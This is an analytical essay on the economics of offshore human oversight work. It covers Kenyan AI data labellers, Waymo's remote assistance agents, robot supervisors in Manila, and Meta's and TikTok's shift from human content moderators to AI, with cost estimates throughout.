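The true increase would be somewhat larger. To double take-home pay, an employer also has to pay more tax on the workers' behalf. And according to Sama, the $12.50 covered the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders as well as labellers. If there was one analyst on $2 for every five labellers on $1.32, for example, take-home pay would total $1.72 per hour of labelling, and doubling it would add 14% to the $12.50. A contractor might also set its price as a fixed multiple of wages, so that doubling wages would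 double the bill. A client could reasonably refuse to pay that, because costs such as office rent in Nairobi don't double when wages do.

Raising the labellers' pay to the American contractors' $15 an hour would have been a seven- to elevenfold increase, but with everything else fixed, it would only have roughly doubled the bill, to about $26 an hour.

OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion at the time of TIME's report, and its contracts with Sama were worth only about $200,000, which buys 16,000 hours at $12.50. Both companies said that OpenAI never paid the full amount, because Sama ended the work early. Doubling everyone's take-home pay for those 16,000 hours would have cost between $21,000 and $32,000, so OpenAI can't have needed low wages to afford this annotation. Low wages may matter much more to a platform that moderates millions of posts a day and earns very little on each.

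The speed of the work affected the cost per passage much more than the wage did. Three workers told TIME that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. A shift cost OpenAI $112.50. That is $1.61 per passage at Sama's pace but 45 cents at 250 per shift, of which the junior labeller received about five cents. A client who doubled the wage and let the labellers work at Sama's stated pace would pay about four times the 45 cents per passage, almost entirely because of the slower pace.

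The contract shows roughly who gained from the wage gap. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for an hour of Kenyan labour, including managers and offices, while American contractors received $15 in pay alone. Offshoring saved OpenAI $2.50 an hour if Americans would have needed no overhead, and about $13, nearly the whole wage gap, if they would have needed the same overhead as the Kenyans. Nobody outside Sama knows how much of the $12.50 was profit. The workers gained whatever the job paid above their next best option, which for some may have been very little. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller was guaranteed to take home.

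### How employers might absorb a raise

A monopsony is a market with so few buyers that each can influence the price. In a labour market, an employer with this power pays workers less than their work is worth to it.

For example, suppose a contractor employs 100 moderators at $2 an hour, and to attract 1% more of them it must offer 0.5% more. To hire one more person it has to pay $2.01, and it has to give the other 100 the extra cent too. The new moderator therefore costs $3.01 an hour, so the contractor stops hiring once another moderator would be worth about $3. In general, if a 1% rise in pay attracts *e*% more workers, then

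wage = value of the last worker hired × *e* / (1 + *e*).

Here *e* is 2, and the moderators get two thirds of what the last of them is worth.

Now suppose a union or a law raises pay to $2.50. Every moderator is still worth more than that to the contractor, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone. It may even hire more, because the next moderator now costs $2.50 instead of $3.01. It would start to cut jobs only if pay rose above $3. The employer in this example could therefore raise pay by 50% without reducing the amount of checking. In a competitive market, the moderators would already be getting $3, and some would lose their jobs if pay rose any further.

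Some of the evidence fits monopsony. GIZ describes a market in which a few large technology firms set the terms and scattered workers have little bargaining power. In a competitive market, reading descriptions of child abuse all day should pay clearly more than answering a telephone, and in Nairobi it apparently didn't. But high unemployment could produce the same result, because if receptionist jobs are scarce, people will take worse work for less, even when many employers compete to hire them.

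Power over workers also doesn't give a contractor power over its clients. A contractor that underpays its moderators may pass most of the gain to a large platform by charging a low price, which leaves it no spare profit to fund a raise. The platform would have to pay instead. It could probably afford to, but if only Kenyan wages rise, it could also move the contract, and Brinatti and colleagues' estimates suggest that buyers of remote work do this readily. Buyers are therefore more likely to absorb a pay rise across many countries than a rise in one, even if workers in both cases earn less than their work is worth.

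Wage records alone can't settle how much more the checking is worth to clients than it costs. A payslip shows what a moderator costs, but not what the client thinks the checking is worth or how many mistakes an hour of work catches. To learn whether clients would keep buying at a different price, one would need to count checks before and after a price change.

### Whether the pay is fair

Critics of offshore AI work object to more than the hourly rate. GIZ found that many workers have short contracts or no written terms, and that software tracks their keystrokes and errors. Non-disclosure agreements often stop them from reporting harm. Posted rates can also overstate what workers receive. The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Scale AI freelancers and found that the company routinely delayed or cancelled payments, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor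 exploitation that powers AI*.

The psychological harm is the most serious complaint. Du and Okolo cite a 2025 survey by Equidem, a labour rights organisation, in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents, including panic attacks, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The survey is too small to show how common such harm is, but the individual accounts are severe. One former moderator whom Du and Okolo mention read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day and said he lost his family because of the effects. All four of the Sama workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

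The defence of these jobs is that workers' local alternatives are worse. The Post Millennial's *OpenAI used Kenyan workers to filter child sex abuse, bestiality material* calculates that the lowest-paid labeller would earn about $2,851 a year, compared with a Kenyan average of $1,979. That average appears to be income per head, which includes children and people without jobs, so it makes the pay look better than it was. The receptionist's minimum wage is a fairer comparison, and less favourable to Sama. Still, some of the best evidence for the defence comes from the workers. One recalled that when Sama told them it was ending the work to protect them, they answered that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

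Defenders and critics may both be right about the facts, since people can value a job and still be harmed by it. They disagree about whether to compare the job with the worker's other options, as defenders do, or with what the client could easily afford, as critics do. On the critics' comparison, their case is strong, at least for OpenAI's contracts, where doubling the pay would have added between a tenth and a third to a very small bill.

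Some protections would also be cheap. The Sama workers said pressure to be productive made counselling sessions rare, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. An hour of counselling takes up about 2% of a 45-hour paid week, so it would raise the cost of each label by about the same percentage, plus the therapist's fee. Du and Okolo suggest using software to blur graphic images before a person sees them, and they point to Karya, an Indian labelling platform that promises fair wages to rural workers, as a better model.

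Moving the work to a richer country would not remove these problems. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection there. An American moderator would see the same images, and the Kenyan moderator who had been doing the work would need another job.

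## Observed practice: remote supervision of cars and robots

OpenAI's contract with Sama was short, but remote assistance is part of the cost of every robotaxi ride. Waymo has published enough about its staffing for a rough estimate of that cost.

### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how its remote assistance works. The car's software requests help when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. A dispatch system sends the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of task. Checking whether a car is empty takes less training than suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer or a suggested path. The software uses or rejects this advice, and the agent becomes available to help another car.

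Waymo (2024) compares a request for help to phoning a friend and says that the software resolves the vast majority of situations where the car might need it on its own. The scene may change while the car waits for an answer. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car holds back because it has spotted a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes merging back into the road, and the car does so.

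Waymo keeps the hardest work in the United States, where its Event Response Team deals with collisions, police, passengers and towing. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The team also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, although by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

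Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before taking live requests again. In Huang and colleagues' model, a penalty like this makes careful checking worth a worker's effort. The penalty only works if Waymo finds the mistakes, and it looks for them partly by reviewing a sample of requests.

### What the agents cost per ride

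In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time. Its 3,000 cars were giving over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. The agents worked about 11,760 hours a week (70 agents × 168 hours), or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

Those 1.8 minutes cost $0.29 at an illustrative $10 an hour and $0.88 at $30. About half of the agents are in the Philippines. If they cost $10 an hour and the American agents cost $30, remote assistance costs an average of $0.59 a ride, and moving the offshore work to the United States would add $0.29.

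Real rates are hard to find because Waymo doesn't publish what it pays in either country. Uber has advertised a job in Phoenix supporting autonomous vehicles in real time, with base pay of $25.90 an hour. Benefits, management and premises could easily add 50%, bringing the full cost to about $39. For the Philippines, the best available guess may be the $12.50 that OpenAI paid Sama for an hour of Kenyan labour. The gap in the last row of the table is deliberately exaggerated.

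| Assumed hourly cost, Philippines and US | Cost per ride, half offshore | Cost per ride, all in the US | Increase | Increase as a share of revenue per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $30 | $0.59 | $0.88 | $0.29 | 1.7% |
| $12.50 and $39 | $0.76 | $1.15 | $0.39 | 2.3% |
| $5 and $50 | $0.81 | $1.47 | $0.66 | 3.9% |

The last column uses revenue of about $17 a ride. Sacra (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, which comes to $17 a ride at 400,000 rides a week. Sacra also gives 450,000 rides a week for December 2025, which would bring revenue closer to $15 a ride and make the percentages about an eighth higher.

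On the middle assumptions, moving all the offshore work to the United States would cost Waymo about $8 million a year, a little over eight days' revenue. The same amount would buy 70 to 80 cars at the $98,000 to $115,000 per vehicle estimated in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Waymo wants to have around 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

The saving from offshoring is also far smaller than the saving from having no driver. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, the four million miles they cover each week would take human drivers 200,000 hours, 17 times the hours its remote agents work. Waymo could pay those agents several times a taxi driver's wage and still spend much less on labour than a taxi company does.

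Some of the help Waymo buys has to be local. A car can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, and Fortune (2026) reported that people have earned up to $24 for closing one. A tow can pay up to $80. On the middle assumptions, closing one door for $24 costs as much as remote assistance for about 30 rides. Waymo described the door problem as "not too common".

The service has grown since February. In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides and driving six million miles a week, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site. Waymo's recall filings that month covered 4,488 cars. The company doesn't seem to have updated its count of agents. If it still has 70 on duty, each ride now takes about 1.4 minutes of their time. If staffing has kept pace with the fleet, there are about 105, and each ride takes 2.1 minutes. On the middle assumptions, an all-American workforce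 would add between 31 and 47 cents to the cost of a ride, so growth hasn't changed the estimate much.

Rides are also an imperfect unit, because cars need help when they are empty too. The car that passed the school bus in Austin was empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state regulator data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If Waymo cut its empty miles, it would probably need less remote assistance per ride, even with the same software and wages.

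Waymo is therefore very unlikely to need Philippine wages to afford remote assistance. A fare increase of 2% to 4% would cover the difference, and getting a stranded robotaxi moving again is worth far more than 39 cents. Regulators can also cost Waymo much more than its agents do. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

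### Why half the agents are in the Philippines

Eight million dollars a year is still worth saving, and Waymo may expect the saving to grow with the fleet. It also has other reasons to use the Philippines. It runs four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and when one has an outage, its work moves automatically to the others. A night shift from 9 pm to 6 am in Arizona runs from noon to 9 pm in Manila, so Philippine agents can cover it during their waking hours.

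CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) also cites good English and workers with backgrounds in mapping, vehicle tracking and driver-assistance technology. Its sources are connected to the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association, which has an interest in promoting the country's workforce. Plenty of Americans have the same skills, so the Philippines' advantage is probably that it offers them at a lower price.

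### What Markey's survey found

Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026 and published its findings in March. Some of the six companies that keep remote supervision in the United States are also selective in hiring. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, strongly prefers applicants with autonomous-vehicle experience and a science degree in a related field. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and may take robotaxis out of service if the assistants are overloaded. A company struggling to afford oversight would probably not make any of these choices.

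These operators run much smaller fleets than Waymo, which makes their choice to pay American rates more striking. A company with ten cars on the road needs at least one person on duty, and that person might be able to supervise forty. Small operators therefore probably pay for more idle time per ride than Waymo does. But they are still building their businesses, so they may be tolerating costs that they wouldn't accept once established.

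Markey objects to offshore assistance partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. The figures come from the companies' answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey:

| Company | Location of assistants | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
| Waymo | Arizona and Michigan | 150 (median) |
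| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Waymo | Philippines | 250 (median) |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |

Waymo's claim that physical distance matters less than the network holds up fairly well. Its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency, and signals from Motional's cars take longer to reach an agent in Nevada than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines. Markey's office argues that the claim is undermined because Waymo's signals take 100 milliseconds longer to reach the Philippines than to reach its American centres.

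Whether 100 milliseconds matters depends on what the person is doing. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote assistant takes seconds to answer, so an extra 200 milliseconds for the round trip makes little difference, especially if the car is stationary. Rare long delays might matter more, but a median doesn't show them.

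The second objection concerns licences. Waymo's Philippine agents must have a valid Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. They must also have a clean driving record, and they receive training on local American road rules. At the other companies, every assistant has an American licence except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's concern is reasonable, since an agent who is asked about a traffic signal needs to know what it means in that state. But Waymo could address it by testing agents on American road rules and publishing the results, which would cost far less than moving the jobs.

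The school-bus incident in Austin doesn't support either objection. Markey's office asked whether the agent who wrongly answered "No" had an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was at one of Waymo's American centres, where latency is lower. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB, and presumably most of them had American licences. Waymo had announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars, when federal regulators were already investigating similar incidents. Neither the human check nor the new software, if this car had it, prevented a kind of violation that Waymo already knew about.

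Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to reject unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this with every software release. In the video with the cyclist, for example, the car could detect a reason to wait that the agent's route didn't account for. But if an agent gives a wrong answer about a bus's signals, the car may not detect any reason to wait, because the road ahead can be physically clear.

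In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced forthcoming legislation on where assistants work and what qualifications they have, and on latency and reporting. The reporting rules would reveal the most about how much checking the companies pay for.

### What the missing intervention rates could hide

None of the seven companies told Markey how often remote sessions take place or how often they change what the car does. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility said that companies measure them differently, so a comparison could mislead. This argument has some merit, because a car that requests confirmation when it could proceed alone will make more requests than one that requests help only when it is stuck, and it may well be safer. But the risk of a misleading comparison is a reason to publish both of the figures Markey asked for, along with definitions.

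Staffing numbers can't fill the gap. Waymo's 11,760 hours a week come to about 10.6 seconds of agents' time for every mile driven. If *n* is the number of requests per mile, *t* the seconds of agent time each one takes, and *u* the share of paid time that agents spend answering requests, then

*n* × *t* = 10.6 × *u*.

If each request takes 15 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time, a car makes a request about every two miles, or five per ride, counting miles driven without a passenger. If agents are busy 7% of the time, it makes one every 20 miles, or one for every two rides. What Waymo has published is consistent with both rates, although the cars would need help ten times as often in the first case.

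They also imply different responses to a rise in wages. Agents who are busy 7% of the time are mostly paid to wait, so Waymo could cut staff considerably and still answer every request, although some cars would wait longer at busy times. A company whose agents are busy 70% of the time could cut far fewer of them before it had to send them fewer requests or give each request less attention.

The error rate has the same problem. Five requests per ride would be two million a week, and if agents got one in a thousand wrong, they would make 2,000 mistakes. At one request for every two rides, the same error rate would produce 200. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the school-bus mistake was a rare lapse or one of thousands. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including its training, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice, but Waymo's description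 of the audit covers procedures and doesn't include an error rate.

Partial disclosures can be misleading too. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages are consistent with a steep fall in the need for help, but also with a slight rise. If there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 involved obstacles and 10 involved something else. The total would now be about 11 if there were still 10 of the other kind, but about 106 if the other kind had grown to 100.

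### Shop robots run from Manila

Telexistence, a startup in Tokyo, makes robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores. Staff at another company, Astro Robotics, monitor the robots from Manila day and night. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help pick it up. Unlike Waymo's agents, these operators control the machine's movements directly, but their mistakes matter less because nobody is likely to get hurt.

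About 60 people remotely supervise the shelf-stacking robots for $250 to $315 a month each and step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World. The robots are in more than 300 stores, which Rest of World placed in Tokyo. South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* described an earlier plan for 300 stores across Japan.

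The operators' pay comes to between $15,000 and $18,900 a month, or $50 to $63 per store. Tokyo's official minimum wage was ¥1,226 an hour from October 2025, or about $1,440 for a 176-hour month at ¥150 to the dollar. Sixty people on that wage would cost $288 per store, about five times as much as in Manila. These figures leave out overheads in both places. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* gives Japan's average minimum wage as nearly $2,400 a month, which is too high, since Tokyo's minimum is the highest in the country.

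Sixty people each working 176 hours a month provide about 35 hours of supervision per store a month, or 70 minutes a day. If the supervisors earned Tokyo's minimum wage, a robot would have to save more than 70 minutes of minimum-wage shelf-stocking a day to cover their pay alone. At Manila wages, it has to save only 12 to 15 minutes.

How much the wage gap matters therefore depends on how much work the robot does, which does not seem to be public. If the robot replaces three hours of stocking a day, worth about $745 a month, supervision takes 7% to 8% of that value at Manila pay and 39% at Tokyo pay. The service could survive on Tokyo wages, but with much less left to cover the robot. If the robot replaces only one hour a day, supervision at Tokyo pay costs more than the labour the robot saves. Telexistence depends on the wage gap much more than Waymo does, because its robot replaces low-paid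 work and still needs a lot of human time.

Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, gives another reason for going offshore, which is that shelf-stockers in Japan are hard to find and expensive. That is a good reason to buy a robot but a weaker one for supervising it from Manila, because 60 supervisors are few compared with the staff of 300 shops. Still, a company hiring supervisors in Tokyo at the minimum wage would compete with its customers for the same scarce workers.

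The staffing figures allow a rough check on the 4%. Sixty full-time workers covering every hour of the week means about 14 on duty at a time, or one for every 21 stores. If each store has one robot that works constantly and needs a person 4% of the time, then 12 robots need someone at any given moment, which would keep 14 people very busy. But Aruco, a French technology site, reports that one operator can supervise up to about 50 robots. At 4%, two of those 50 would need help at once, and one person with one headset can't help both. Either the robots are idle for much of the day, or the 4% refers to something else, such as the share of drinks that a robot fails to place.

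The Filipino operators are also helping to train the AI systems meant to replace them. If the intervention rate fell from 4% to 1% and staffing fell in proportion, only about 15 jobs would remain. Supervision at Tokyo's minimum wage would then cost $72 per store, not much more than it costs in Manila today, so the company could afford to move the work to Japan.

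## Observed practice: content moderation

Content moderators have been training their own replacements for years, much as the robot operators in Manila are now. Each decision to remove a post or leave it up is a labelled example, and platforms use such examples to build software that makes the same decisions. By June 2026, such software had taken over about half of the requests for human review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

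### How a post reaches a person

On a large platform, software usually screens a post first by estimating how likely it is to break a rule. The software removes the post if the estimate is very high and leaves it up if the estimate is very low. Posts in between may go to a person, as may posts that users report. The escalation rate therefore depends partly on where the platform sets its two thresholds. The platform can cut its review costs by moving the thresholds closer together, without announcing any change in its rules.

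The post then waits in a queue. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), which draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations, describes moderators who must finish one item before moving on to the next. Software records their speed, accuracy and idle time, and a worker who misses a target may get a warning or lose a bonus. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task. Another said moderators couldn't skip any "tickets". These are individual accounts, so they don't show what is typical.

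Banning moderators from skipping items is bad for oversight as well as for the moderators. A moderator who doesn't understand a dialect has to guess, and the records don't distinguish the guess from a confident decision. If the platform later trains a model on those records, it trains on the guesses too.

Users can appeal decisions they disagree with. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids large online platforms from deciding appeals by automated means alone. But appeals are a weaker check than the queue, because they happen only when someone complains. If a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 5% of the authors appeal, human reviewers can restore at most 50 of them on appeal.

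### Which steps are offshore

Platforms mostly offshore the decisions in the moderation queue. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026) identifies 17 firms that do content moderation and annotation. Ten of them operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Their clients are mainly in the United States and Europe. The map is based on company websites and former workers' knowledge. It may miss some sites because outsourcing firms sometimes describe this work only as "call centre services".

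Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Only 14 of the 81 still had a job when they answered, and a moderators' union distributed the questionnaire, so people with grievances may be overrepresented.

Companies tend to keep the work of writing the rules and handling the most serious cases in richer countries. TikTok's Dublin office, for example, employs the people who write its rules, experts on particular languages and markets, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism. A union letter quoted in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described Dublin as where TikTok designs and manages safety for much of the world.

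Content moderation work is easy to move between countries, which helped bring it to Kenya. GIZ notes that companies can enter or leave a country digitally, with little physical set-up, and can suddenly leave workers without income.

### Meta's plan and its tests

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over "the next few years" it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI systems, which use large language models, to enforce its rules. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, a Bloomberg report, names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators and puts the number of outside contractors in the thousands.

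In Meta's early results, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another reduced user reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. A third caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

These results are impressive, but Meta chose which ones to publish and gave no sample sizes. They also come from areas where the rules are fairly clear, such as celebrity impersonation, whereas deciding whether a post is satire or incitement takes knowledge of the speaker and the country.

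Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company will switch to a new AI system only once it consistently performs better than the existing ones in all of Meta's tests, which include a comparison with its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the rules and evaluate the models. They will also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decide when to inform the police. Meta does not promise that people will make the final decision on appeals over single posts.

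The difficulty of meeting this condition depends on which human reviewers the model is compared with. If they have 50 seconds per item and can't skip the ones they don't understand, a model doesn't need to be very good to beat them. Cheap, hurried human review may therefore have made it easier to justify replacing reviewers with models. Experienced reviewers are harder to beat if they have enough time.

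Outsiders can't check how Meta applies the condition. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language.

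### Half the requests in a few months

The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Contractors would lose their jobs first, as Meta let their employers' contracts expire. The figures covered advertisements as well as posts and came from four people familiar with the plans, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

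When AI takes over half the requests, human work may fall by less than half. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests take a person 20 seconds each and the other 20 take 100 seconds each. If AI handles 50 of the easy ones, human working time falls by only 28%. The average request left for people then takes 52 seconds instead of 36, so a platform that kept its old time targets would rush moderators through harder cases.

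Meta told the Financial Times that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers found 800 of 1,000 violations and wrongly removed 100 harmless posts, the models would find 880 violations, miss 120 and wrongly remove 87 harmless posts, assuming "mistakes" means wrongful removals.

The averages are also much less impressive than the March results. If the models catch twice as much sexual solicitation but only 10% more violations overall, they must do much less well in other areas, unless solicitation is a tiny part of the total. They may be worse than people in some areas.

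Meta has since told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Test results for one model don't automatically hold for another, so Meta would have to repeat its comparisons after each switch. One insider said that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout is too fast for the amount of oversight.

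In November, Meta employees made similar complaints to the Guardian. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees also said that the models handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

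The Guardian's report, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), included one set of figures from outside the company. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. This is weak evidence about AI because the count depends on who reports takedowns to the group and doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules. Meta denied any political bias and repeated its figures of 13% and 10%.

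### TikTok's cuts

TikTok is also moving to "AI-first" moderation, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In August 2025, it dismissed 300 content moderators in London, a few weeks after cutting teams of 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. On July 1, 2026, it announced that it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in its moderation and safety department. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) adds that 320 new posts will offset about half of those losses. TikTok is also closing an office of 250 people in Nashville, including moderation staff, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026).

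All these places have high wages, and AI isn't the only replacement for workers there. Israel reports that the platforms are moving part of the work to countries with lower costs. They would have no reason to do this if they wanted only to automate. Low wages are keeping people in that part of the work, though not the same people.

Countries with cheaper labour have lost jobs too. The 2025 cuts also hit several TikTok offices in Asia and Africa, and in July 2026 TikTok dismissed staff in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Without the number of moderators in each country before and after the cuts, it is impossible to tell whether low-wage sites lost a smaller share of their staff.

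Some cuts may have had little to do with AI. In Barcelona, 2,062 people who worked for Meta's contractor Telus lost their jobs in 2025, a year before Meta announced its new plan. Telus cited the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Meta could have been preparing to automate the work, moving it elsewhere or escaping a labour dispute.

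### What a human decision costs

A moderator who takes 50 seconds per item and is never idle makes 72 decisions an hour. The table again uses $39 an hour for the United States and Sama's $12.50 for Kenya, although Sama's rate was for annotation.

| Reviewer | Cost per hour | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, at Sama's price | $12.50 | 17 cents |
| Kenya, take-home pay doubled from $1.32 | $13.82 | 19 cents |
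| Kenya, take-home pay cut to zero | $11.18 | 16 cents |
| United States | $39 | 54 cents |

Meta doesn't appear to have published the cost of a decision by one of its models. If it were one cent, a person making 72 decisions an hour could match it only at a loaded cost of 72 cents an hour, about half the take-home pay of the lowest-paid Sama labellers. Even if Kenyan moderators worked for nothing, the contractor's other costs and margin would make each of their decisions cost about 16 times the model's assumed cost.

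In this example, the moderators' pay hardly affects the choice between a person and a model. Doubling it would change that choice only if the model cost between 17 and 19 cents per decision. A model's price may fall in that narrow range for some content, because long videos cost more to process than short texts. A contractor could save more by cutting its overheads.

The pace of work matters much more. One manager told Pidoux and colleagues that he had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. If each worker had to complete 50 tasks in a nine-hour shift, a task would cost $2.25 at Sama's price, 13 times as much as in the table. Compared with a model, people are most expensive on the slow, difficult cases where their judgement is probably most valuable.

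A cheap model wouldn't replace people if it were much less accurate. In the earlier example, where an AI reviewer caught 20% of errors and a person caught 80%, the firm's choice depended on the wage. If the model catches more errors than the person and costs less, as Meta's figures imply, the firm would choose the model at any positive wage.

A person might still be worth paying for as a second check. In the earlier example, 1% of items are wrong and each uncaught error costs the firm $50. If a model catches 88% of the errors and a person would catch 80% of the rest, the person's check is worth 4.8 cents per item. The firm would pay for it on every item only if labour cost less than about $3.50 an hour. These assumptions favour the human check, because an error on a single post probably costs a platform much less than $50, and because people and models may miss the same errors. A platform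 that cares only about its own losses would therefore use people only for the most doubtful or most serious cases, which is roughly what Meta says it is doing.

The Financial Times put Meta's savings at billions of dollars a year, which seems too high to come only from replacing low-paid workers. If Meta had 20,000 outside moderators and saved $2 billion by replacing all of them, each would have cost $100,000 a year. A moderator working 2,000 hours a year costs $25,000 at Sama's price and $78,000 at the American one. Meta may have many more moderators than that, the figure may include other savings, such as not having to hire more people as its platforms grew, or it may be exaggerated.

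### Which languages get reviewers

Platforms seem to have few moderators for widely spoken African languages, even though labour is cheap where they are spoken, which suggests that low wages do not determine how much human review a platform buys. Pidoux and colleagues cite research showing that platforms give little or no moderation to some regions of the Global South, even after incitement to genocide in Tigray, in Ethiopia. Yet outsourcing firms in some of the same countries moderate posts for English-speaking markets, and speakers of the local languages would work for the same low wages. Their own markets do not earn the platform enough to make errors there costly. The same was true of Afghanistan, where Facebook hired few moderators despite having millions of users.

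Europe offers a cleaner test, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. French, Spanish and Portuguese have many speakers in lower-wage countries, while Danish and Finnish have very few. If wages determine staffing, a platform should have more moderators per user for Portuguese than for Danish. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time moderators however few users a language has, which raises the number per user for small languages. Platforms also don't have to report which country the moderators work in.

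AI could bring some moderation to languages that have had none, and even a mediocre model may be an improvement for a language with no human reviewers. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

But a model that can process a language may still judge content in it poorly, and an overall average can hide this. Suppose 80% of decisions are in English and people make errors at the same rate in every language. If the models make 20% fewer errors than people in English and 15% more in other languages, they make 13% fewer overall, which is Meta's figure. Both Meta and the employees who complain about errors outside English could then be right.

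### Better results or lower costs

Meta says it is making the change because the models do the job better, and denies that it is doing so to save money. Critics point partly to the timing. In the week before the March announcement, Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff to offset the cost of AI, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. Meta's Irish spokesperson called that report speculative, but heise writes that the company later announced cuts of about 10%. The Financial Times' sources also said that Meta wanted to use the savings from moderation to help pay for its AI investments.

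The two explanations are compatible, since a company will switch to a reviewer that is both better and cheaper. They lead to different predictions only where the models are worse than people. In those areas, Meta will keep human reviewers if it cares most about quality, but if it mainly wants to save money, it will replace them as long as the extra errors cost it less than the reviewers did.

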